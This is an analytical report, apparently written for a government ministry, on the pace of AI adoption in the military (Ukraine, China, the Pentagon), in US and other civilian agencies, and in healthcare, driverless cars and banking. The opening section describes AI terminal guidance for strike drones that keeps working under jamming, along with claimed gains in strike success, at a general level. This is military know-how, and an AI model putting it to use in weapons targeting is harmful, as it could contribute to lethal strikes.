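AI is particularly useful in the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot marks a target on a screen and the drone steers itself towards it, even if jamming then cuts the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reports that this guidance can raise the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The numbers are rough, and the people best placed to supply them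 often make or use the drones. But even half that improvement would explain why units want the software.

Ukraine has also changed how units get equipment. Drone units earn points for hits they confirm on video, and can spend them on drones and other gear in an online marketplace called Brave1 Market. This lets the people who use the equipment choose it, without waiting for a ministry to write a requirement. But it could also tempt them to go after whichever targets earn the most points. Buying from many small manufacturers also leaves the army with a large variety of drones to repair and train people on.

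Unlike a frontier model, most of this AI does one job, on a small chip, in a drone that may cost only a few hundred dollars. If an update fails, the unit loses some drones and tries again, whereas a bad update to a fighter aircraft could kill the pilot. The Pentagon could copy Ukraine's direct contact between users and engineers, but it couldn't accept as much failure in most of its weapons.

Ukraine was slow to formally approve Delta, the software that shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are. Volunteers and soldiers began developing it several years before the full-scale invasion of 2022, but the government didn't approve it for the whole armed forces until February 2023. Soldiers were already using it regularly in combat by then.

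### China

China's leaders have said for years that they want "intelligentised" armed forces, but the military publishes no figures comparable to the GenAI.mil user counts, so researchers rely mostly on its purchasing notices and professional journals.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou analysed more than 2,800 notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The winners included many private companies and universities alongside the big state-owned arms makers. So the Chinese military has wide access to civilian AI expertise, and it is buying a lot. But a contract notice doesn't show that the system worked or that any unit used it. For example, the Pentagon's contracts in July 2025 gave reason to expect Claude on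 GenAI.mil, but it wasn't included.

Chinese military experts also see obstacles to their forces' use of AI. Bresnick's earlier *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles in which experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and the difficulty of testing and trusting AI. Some of them may exaggerate these problems to win funding, but many of the same problems appear in American audits, which makes the concerns more believable.

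China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its military has to depend on exercises and other countries' wars for evidence of how well AI works. The Pentagon could see how Maven performed against real targets in Iran, and Ukraine gets such evidence every day. Xi Jinping's removal of many senior officers for corruption probably makes the remaining officers more cautious about big purchases, though it could equally make them eager to report progress.

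Kyle Chan testified that China is concentrating on using AI widely instead of racing to AGI, but he was talking mainly about the whole economy. If China's armed forces follow the same approach, they could benefit a lot from models somewhat behind the American frontier. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether they are ahead of or behind the Pentagon in integrating AI, and their silence doesn't mean they are slow.

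### Was AI 2027 right about the Pentagon?

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon quietly signs a contract with OpenBrain in late 2026 and then integrates its AI slowly. The real Pentagon signed with OpenAI in June 2025, well over a year earlier. The Pentagon and the AI companies announced their deals, and one deal led to lawsuits in two federal courts. *AI 2027* did predict the type of contract correctly.

It is harder to judge whether integration has been slow, because the scenario doesn't say how long a fast integration would take. OpenAI's experience fits the prediction best, since ChatGPT took 14 months to reach even an office platform. The supply system fits too. Maven fits badly, because Claude went from its first use at the Pentagon to supporting a major war in about a year. That is very fast for military technology, although it helped that Claude was added to a system that had taken years to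 build and already had thousands of trained users.

I think the prediction was right about most of the Pentagon but wrong about targeting, which is the part that matters most in a war. The scenario also missed the biggest setback of the year, which had little to do with slow purchasing. Unlike the scenario's OpenBrain, Anthropic refused two of the government's demands and lost most of its defence business.

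The scenario predicts that command networks still won't have the latest models in August 2027, but a frontier company's model was already in Maven, the Pentagon's main command software, in March 2026. The prediction could still come true if the models in Maven are well behind the frontier by August 2027. If the Pentagon manages to apply its 30-day target for new models to Maven as well as to office chatbots, the prediction will have been too pessimistic.

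## How far have civilian governments got with AI?

Most large civilian agencies in the US now give their staff a chatbot, but few public services work differently because of AI. Unlike the Pentagon, these agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses. The lists are a good guide to what agencies are trying, but not to how many people use each tool or whether it works.

### What do American agencies report?

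The most detailed study so far is Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026). It draws on the agencies' AI inventories, White House memoranda, public comments on AI regulation, a decade of federal job listings, and interviews with 11 current and former employees of eight agencies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses reported | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
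| Share from the top five agencies | 65.5% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Share from all large agencies | – | 69% | 76% |

The number of reported uses grew fivefold in two years. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest annual increase at 105%, while Wirtschafter calculated 69%. The higher figure is based on an early 2024 count of 1,757 uses. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives 2,133 for that year's final inventory.

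Some of the growth came from better reporting. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* had 241 entries in 2024, up 1,507% from about 15 the year before. The department is unlikely to have adopted AI that quickly.

In 2025, Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs (VA), Energy and Justice reported the most uses. Agencies with more than 15,000 staff reported 211 uses each on average, while those with fewer than 1,000 reported five. Small agencies aren't necessarily slower, because they report more uses relative to their size. The average large agency has roughly 100,000 staff, so it reports about two uses per thousand people, while a small agency with five uses reports more than five per thousand. The trend is better evidence of a divide, because the average rose from 114 to 211 at large agencies but only from four to five at small ones.

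### What counts as one use?

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to help with its work. One entry can therefore be a national benefits system or a tool one office is thinking of buying.

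Agencies can also report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, writing code and unlocking a phone by face recognition. If our ministry rebuilt its casework around AI and gave 10,000 people a chatbot for drafting letters, it would list the casework as one entry in the inventory and could report the chatbot by ticking a box.

Agencies interpret the rules differently. Brookings found that some reported the statistical programming languages R and Stata as AI uses. Two Justice Department offices seem to have listed the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, one as "high-impact" and the other as not. Earlier inventories were worse. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies.

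The Pentagon had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is fewer than the 447 at Health and Human Services, even though the Pentagon spends far more on AI. The count measures uses rather than users, so it would not have changed just because the number of Maven users doubled.

About half of the civilian uses either haven't reached a pilot or have already ended. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of 3,611 uses. Wirtschafter found that nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies reported a stage were in a pilot or an earlier stage. If both figures are right, at most about 1,500 uses were fully running, and at least 300 were pilots.

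An agency can also list many AI uses without having any in operation. The Small Business Administration had 21 on an internal list in 2024, but by March 2025 each had been paused, shut down or never deployed, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Its first public inventory, a year later, had seven uses, and officials said that none was close to full implementation (MeriTalk, *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*).

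### What holds agencies back?

Wirtschafter blames a shortage of technical staff, cautious managers, public distrust, and the slow purchasing, budgeting and security approval that also delay the Pentagon.

The staff shortage is the best documented of these. Of 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, just under 3% mentioned AI skills. The annual number of listings that did so reached 318 in 2024, when the Biden administration was trying to hire AI specialists. Between the start of 2025 and March 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise. The Trump administration's job cuts may also have disproportionately affected recently hired specialists, because employees on probation are easier to dismiss. The IRS lost 63 people who had been working on AI, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026).

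Technologists who had expanded a successful pilot told Wirtschafter they had needed a supervisor who explicitly let them experiment. She suspects the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the administration set up to cut waste, made other staff more hesitant by linking AI to job losses. This is plausible, since staff have little reason to help test software that might replace them.

Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses whose origin is known, but only about half of those still in development. Agencies may be able to build prototypes themselves but need vendors to make them work for thousands of people. Or they may have started more of their own projects recently. If the first explanation is right, an agency that loses its specialists will depend even more on vendors and have fewer people who can judge whether the products are good.

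An agency that wants to improve an AI system by asking the public about it may need OMB's approval, which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires for some surveys and forms. Approval can take six to nine months, and the agency may have replaced the model by then.

I find public distrust the least convincing of these causes. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but Wirtschafter gives no example of an agency that delayed a system for this reason.

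### Chatbots and changed services

Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the US government's 24 major agencies had deployed a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop. He can't have meant 10,000 at each agency, because at least six of the 24, including the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation, had fewer than 10,000 staff, which leaves at most three quarters that could qualify. But even a looser version of the claim implies that access to chatbots is now normal at major agencies.

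Regular use is harder to establish. More than 95,000 people, about a fifth of VA's staff, use its internal chatbot, VA GPT, and they report saving two to three hours a week. If they are right, VA has gained the equivalent of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 full-time employees, which should show up in its results.

Few of the reported uses involve the services people rely on most. According to *AI in Action*, a federal summary of the 2024 inventory, a little over 100 uses, or about one in twenty, directly supported "high impact" service providers, such as the offices that handle veterans' benefits and social security. The evidence therefore mostly shows staff getting new tools for their existing work.

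The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid is an exception. It handles 4 to 5 million claims a day with about 500 fraud investigators, or at least 8,000 each. About 250 AI models flag suspicious bills daily, and investigators and lawyers spend hours on the riskiest cases. This counts as integration because nobody could work through that many claims by hand. The agency says its fraud "war room" saved nearly $2 billion in its first year, but that figure reflects the work of its staff as well as the models.

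### Disability claims at VA

VA's counterpart to our ministry's claims software is Automated Decision Support. It searches a veteran's records for relevant medical evidence and compiles it for a caseworker, who still makes the decision. VA first tried it in December 2021 on claims about high blood pressure at its office in Boise, Idaho, then gradually added other conditions and offices. There is therefore no single date when the pilot became a full system, but VA has been using the software for well over four years.

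FedTech reports that the system helped cut the average claim time from 141 days to 81. The backlog also fell below 100,000 claims for the first time since 2020. But the 141-day average seems to date from about January 2025, when the software had been in use for three years, so its introduction can't explain the whole drop. Claims had also surged after Congress extended benefits in 2022 to more veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards, and waits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway as that surge passed.

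VA had a good opportunity to compare similar claims with and without the software early on, when only some of its offices had it.

VA also reports that it decides 94% of individual issues correctly but only 83% of whole claims. A claim may cover several issues, such as a bad knee and hearing loss, and it counts as correct only if VA gets all of them right. If the probability of getting an issue right is 0.94 and errors are independent, the probability of getting all three issues right in a three-issue claim is:

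0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.83

The two numbers are therefore consistent, but the lower one matters more to a veteran waiting for a decision. About one claim in six contains a mistake. Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told a House hearing in April 2026 that VA should give quality more weight than speed. But these error rates cover all VA claims, so they don't show whether the software made decisions better or worse.

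VA reported 215 high-impact uses in 2025, almost half the federal total. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA's latest inventory has less detail than the previous one on how the department protects veterans. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across federal agencies lacked some of the required information about managing risks.

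This matters more once software is part of casework, because one mistake can affect every case it handles. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which didn't use AI, calculated debts as if welfare recipients had earned their annual income evenly through the year, and wrongly told hundreds of thousands of them that they owed the government money.

### Does government still trail business?

In April 2025, Vaintrob argued for helping the US government catch up with the private sector on AI, and used three statistics to show that it was behind. None of them is a good measure of the gap today.

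She wrote that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI. The apparent source is Makridis and Alterovitz, in *AI in the US Public Sector vs. Private Sector*, who found shares of about 2% and 0.25% in 2023. That is a ratio of eight, so the gap was larger than she said. (The private share had grown fourfold since 2017, which may explain the mistake.)

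A newer comparison, apparently from Australia, found a smaller gap. In February 2026, 2.7% of government job listings mentioned AI, compared with 6.2% of all listings. The job site Indeed estimated that government was nine to 16 months behind, according to HRD's *Indeed report shows uneven AI uptake across employers*. American agencies have advertised for few AI specialists since 2025, so they are probably still behind too, but it is unclear by how much.

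The second statistic, that public-sector professionals report using AI less than most Americans, compares a survey about organisations with one about individuals. In a late-2024 survey by Amazon's cloud business, 12% of IT decision-makers in government, education, healthcare and non-profits said their organisation had adopted generative AI. A separate survey found that 28% of US adults used it for work. If 28% of the staff in every organisation used a chatbot on their own initiative, the first survey could still find no adoption. The 12% is also out of date for federal agencies, now that most large ones provide a chatbot.

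Vaintrob said that the Pentagon accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Her data end in 2023, when agencies had committed a total of $675 million. The Pentagon probably still accounts for most of the spending, since its 2025 agreements with four AI companies could be worth more than that total. But spending has become a poor measure of access to AI. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, so a civilian agency could equip its whole staff without visibly changing the contract data.

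### Britain

The National Audit Office, Britain's equivalent of the GAO, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Only 37% had deployed any AI, typically for one or two uses, while 70% were piloting or planning to use it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that old computer systems were a serious obstacle to adopting AI. An estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated, and about a third of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs.

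Britain has better evidence than the US on how much chatbots help civil servants. In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 of them Microsoft's Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. This is a little over two hours a week, similar to the estimate from VA staff.

The Department for Business and Trade examined its trial of 1,000 Copilot licences more closely, watching some staff carry out set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails slightly faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. The evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. This is a good reason to doubt that VA has gained the equivalent of thousands of employees.

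Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to read letters from benefit claimants, up to 25,000 a day, and pick out people who may need urgent help. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department had dropped several other AI projects at the prototype stage, including one meant to speed up disability payments.

### Which governments have moved faster?

Inventories are also a poor way to compare countries. In New Zealand, 44 public service organisations reported 207 uses of AI in 2025, according to Digital.govt.nz's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. That is about three per thousand staff, slightly more than in US civilian agencies. But a small country needs tax, benefits and border systems just as a large one does, so its list will tend to be long for its size.

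Official enthusiasm isn't a reliable guide to how much governments use AI, either. South Korea's science minister calls AI "a matter of survival" for the public sector. His ministry's new in-house team, AI Sapiens, has so far deployed a tool that searches for AI news, Global Government Forum reports.

Estonia has a better claim to be ahead. In 2019 its government set a target of 50 public-sector AI uses by the end of 2020, and its count had passed 100 by 2023, in a country of fewer than 1.4 million people. That count has the same weaknesses as the others, but some of the uses have clearly changed how officials work. Estonia's farm agency analyses satellite images to check whether subsidised farmers have mown their grassland, so inspectors can concentrate on the doubtful fields. Since 2020, the country's unemployment fund has used a model that estimates each client's chance of finding a job,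 which helps advisers decide who needs more of their time.

Both systems depend on good records. Estonian agencies have exchanged data through a shared system, X-Road, since 2001, and they generally can't ask people for information that another agency already holds. An American agency copying the unemployment model might first need years to connect its databases, which Estonia did long before it planned to use AI.

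## How fast does AI spread in regulated industries?

Hospitals, banks and taxi companies have adopted AI much faster for paperwork than for decisions that can seriously hurt someone, even though they don't need Congress to approve their budgets and can earn more by adopting a useful technology before their rivals. Regulation explains part of the difference, but in several of the best-documented cases the technology wasn't good enough yet.

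### How a medical AI device reaches patients

The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Software that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device and needs authorisation, while software that schedules appointments doesn't. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The process usually takes months and often requires no new clinical trial.

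FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, 96% of which had come through the 510(k) pathway. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) put the total at 1,614 by September 2026 and reported that none of the devices uses generative AI. The growth is concentrated in specialties that rely on images (AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*). A company with a new scan reader therefore has an established route to clearance that a company with a diagnostic chatbot lacks. The FDA has published a discussion paper on how it should assess such chatbots and similar products.

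Authorisation lets a company sell a device but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. HeartFlow's software uses a CT scan to estimate how badly a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart, which can spare the patient a more invasive test. The FDA authorised the software in November 2014. Doctors got temporary billing codes for the analysis in 2018 and a permanent one in January 2024, more than nine years after authorisation. A temporary code lets a hospital record the service but doesn't guarantee payment, as *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* points out. In late 2024 only two machine-learning algorithms had permanent codes, one for this heart analysis and one for an eye-screening test, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*.

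Medicare sometimes pays hospitals a supplement for new technology. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of software that spots blocked brain arteries, which could add as much as $1,040 to the payment for treating a stroke. These supplements last only two or three years, after which the hospital has to cover the cost itself.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the insurance claims of about 16 million Americans for AI services with their own billing codes. Between 2018 and 2023, about one in 1,900 people (8,272 patients) received such a service. A heart analysis made up three-quarters of the 14,133 uses. Annual use grew about twentyfold, from only 335 to 6,939.

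| Stage | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,614 devices (September 2026) |
| Permanent billing code | 2 algorithms (late 2024) |
| Billed separately to private insurers | 6,939 uses among 16 million people (2023) |
| Used by hospitals to help interpret images | 55% of hospitals (2025) |

The last row comes from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which reports on a survey of 2,203 hospitals. The figure in that row is much higher than you would expect from the claims data because a hospital can buy image software from its own budget without billing for each use. So a device can spread without a billing code, but only if it saves the hospital money or improves care enough to justify the cost.

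Liability also affects how useful a device is. A doctor who follows wrong advice from software may still face a malpractice claim, so careful doctors check the results, which reduces the time the software saves. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the results of its eye-screening software, which doesn't need a specialist to read the image.

### The sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment by a few hours can kill the patient. In 2018 Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model meant to warn staff of sepsis early. It scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sent an alert when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on, although the FDA hadn't authorised it and no independent researchers had published a test of it.

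Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the tool's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The tool missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one in eight patients with alerts had sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the tool rarely caught cases that doctors had missed.

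A common measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies and found 0.65.

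The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as a warning sign. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could look accurate in tests while flagging cases that staff already suspected.

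Epic's first sepsis prediction model was a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple and old statistical method, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the model's failure to errors that are hard to catch in complex models, but poor choices of data and definitions can ruin a simple model too.

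Epic released a more complex version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the old model in all four, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on the same measure, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Yet at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and it was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

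Replacing a bad model also takes time, even when the same supplier offers a better one. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Automatic note-drafting

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In 2025, 73% of American hospitals used AI scribes, the most common use of AI in Richwine and colleagues' survey. *Beyond human ears* describes a health system where more than 7,000 doctors used scribes in 2.5 million appointments over 14 months.

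The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into health records nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. That is a little above the 56% one would expect if every hospital had followed its plans. Richwine and colleagues report a larger rise in hospitals' use of generative AI, from 32% to 77%, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 2024 survey asked only about AI built into health records (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). Richwine and colleagues also note that generative AI has spread faster than electronic records did from 2011 to 2014, when the federal government was paying hospitals to adopt them.

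But doctors who have an AI scribe often don't use it. In a two-month randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 doctors either received one of two scribes or worked as usual. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Doctors occasionally noticed clinically significant errors in the drafts.

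A larger, non-randomised study compared more than 1,800 scribe users at five hospitals with 6,770 colleagues. Scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The 32% who used a scribe for most visits saved about three times as much time, though they may be the doctors whose work suits it best.

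AI scribes may improve doctors' morale more than their productivity. In a trial of 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, burnout fell by 20% (Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The health system later expanded the scribe to about 800 people, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. But the participants knew whether they had the scribe, which could easily have affected the burnout they reported. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 studies of scribes, found only low-certainty evidence that they save time.

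Hospitals also have a financial reason to buy AI scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* found that doctors with scribes billed for 1.81 more relative value units a week, worth just under $60 at Medicare's 2025 rate. The increase came partly from seeing more patients and partly from billing more for each visit. The policy brief *Ambient AI Scribes and the Coding Arms Race* argues that vendors now sell scribes partly as a way to bill for more complex care. If the notes describe work that doctors previously did without charging, the hospital earns more, but the patient gets the same treatment at a higher price.

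An AI scribe that only drafts notes doesn't need FDA authorisation or its own billing code. The doctor was already responsible for the note and can correct a mistake before it does harm. A device that diagnoses cancer would have none of these advantages, even if it ran on the same model.

### Driverless cars

In 2009 Google started the driverless car project that became Waymo. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla launched its first few robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each passenger seat.

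Arizona's governor invited companies to test driverless cars in 2015, and Texas passed a law allowing them in 2017, so permission had little to do with either delay. The cars weren't yet reliable enough, and companies couldn't improve them quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a chess program can learn by playing itself millions of times in a few hours, whereas a company testing cars on public roads has to expand gradually because mistakes can kill people.

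California was stricter, requiring Waymo to get permits from both the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. The commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours in August 2023, about eight months after Waymo applied and almost three years after the Phoenix launch. The permits account for some of the gap between the two launches, but San Francisco is also harder to drive in than a Phoenix suburb.

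In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. It had good reason to, because the technology had failed and the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

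By early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Baidu's Apollo Go was running a service of similar size, mostly in Chinese cities. This is real adoption, but it is small compared with Uber, which handles about 400,000 trips and deliveries worldwide every 15 minutes.

Permission has become a bigger obstacle as self-driving cars have improved. New York's traffic laws kept Waymo from offering driverless rides there in early 2026, although it was already operating in several other large cities. Reliability still matters. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the company had to suspend the service.

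### Banks

American banks have long had to justify the models they use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It told banks to have each model validated by people who hadn't built it and had enough authority to reject it. Validators were to check that the theory and data made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

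This is fairly straightforward for a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. It is much harder for a chatbot, which can answer the same question in many ways and may change when its supplier updates it. The supplier may also refuse to disclose what data it used for training. Banks have still adopted chatbots for office work. JPMorgan Chase introduced its internal AI assistant in 2024 and had given it to about 200,000 employees by 2025.

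Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the early 1990s, and the software can block a payment before anyone looks at it. But many banks still use simple scorecards for lending. The same supervisors and guidance on models cover both uses, so the guidance alone can't explain the difference.

One reason is that a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, which is easier with a scorecard than with a neural network. Lenders also discover their mistakes much more slowly. When a bank blocks a card by mistake, the customer usually calls within minutes and the bank can unblock it. A borrower may take two years to default, and the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

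### How do other businesses compare?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Both figures come from the same question, but earlier ones aren't comparable because the bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. The rate jumped when it began to ask about any business function.

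The Census figure of 22% is not directly comparable with the 81% of hospitals that use some form of AI. The Census figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a large company, and most American firms are small. A hospital may have thousands of employees, and the survey counts it as a user even if only one department has AI.

In the Census surveys, technology, media and professional services firms have generally been the most likely to use AI. Finance, one of the most regulated industries, has been above average, while restaurants and construction firms have been near the bottom, even though regulation doesn't stop builders from using a chatbot to write quotes. The share of a firm's work done at a computer seems to predict its use of AI better than the amount of regulation does. But the surveys count any use, so they can't show whether regulation keeps banks from using AI for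 their most important decisions.

### How much of the delay comes from regulation?

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether earlier permission would have brought each use much sooner.

| Use | Would earlier permission have helped much? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow's artery analysis after 2014 | No, it already had FDA authorisation | Payment |
| Useful sepsis alerts | No, hospitals could already use them | Reliability |
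| Robotaxis in Arizona and Texas | No | Reliability |
| Waymo in New York | Probably | Permission |
| Diagnostic chatbots | Perhaps | Reliability, and no established route to authorisation |
| Neural networks for lending | Partly | The duty to give reasons, and slow feedback |

These judgements are rough, and the causes overlap. Regulators are often strict because a product is unreliable, and a company liable for crashes has reason to be careful even where regulators don't require it.

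Clerical tools have spread quickly in hospitals and banks. The sepsis alert also spread quickly, even though it dealt with a matter of life and death, because staff were free to ignore its advice and hospitals could turn it on in software they already had. AI spreads most slowly where it has to act on its own and its mistakes are hard to undo. Fraud detection software has to act on its own, but a blocked card is easy to unblock.

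Our ministry could install its claims software almost as easily as hospitals installed the sepsis alert, as long as caseworkers still made the decisions. Finding out whether the software's advice was good would be harder. Everson and colleagues report that in 2024, about a third of the hospitals using predictive AI hadn't checked most of their models for accuracy on their own patients.

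## Does slow adoption show that transformative AI is far off?

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy gradually, at least while organisations have to rearrange their work around it. It is much weaker evidence that AI's capabilities will arrive late, and its relevance to military power depends on the weapon or task. People often confuse these conclusions, for example by treating a hospital's trouble with a sepsis alert as evidence about what AI companies will build by 2028.

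The dispute is mostly about when AI will transform the economy, not the balance of power. The best-known case for a slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### The normal-technology argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Invention, innovation and diffusion run at different speeds. Better models don't immediately become useful products, and useful products don't immediately change how people work.
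2. Diffusion can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change.
3. Where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags especially far behind its capabilities.
4. AI has large economic effects only once it has diffused.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the transformation will take decades. They still think AI is important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they don't expect capabilities to stop improving. Some readers warmed to their essay in August 2025 because GPT-5 had disappointed them, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says these readers had probably misunderstood it. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view, because the argument can be tested only by looking at adoption and its effects.

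Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation. His example is software:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | Unreliability and unfinished details |
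| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote given at a machine learning conference that July, said that adaptation takes decades and had not really started, even in software.

### How far do products lag behind models?

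The first premise is right about the present. In the keynote, Narayanan described tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His measures of reliability include whether an agent succeeds consistently, handles small changes, recognises its own failures and avoids disasters such as deleting a database.

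Suppose our ministry's claims software gets 70% of claims right. A benchmark would report 70% whichever claims it gets wrong, but the software's usefulness depends on where it fails. If it always succeeds on hearing loss and always fails on back injuries, the ministry can use it for hearing loss. But if it fails unpredictably on 30% of every kind of claim, caseworkers have to check everything.

However, some of the lag between model and product is shrinking. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites social media feeds, where a general learning algorithm still needs perhaps a million lines of ordinary code around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, points out that coding agents now write much of such code, including about 90% of the code for Claude Code, itself a coding agent.

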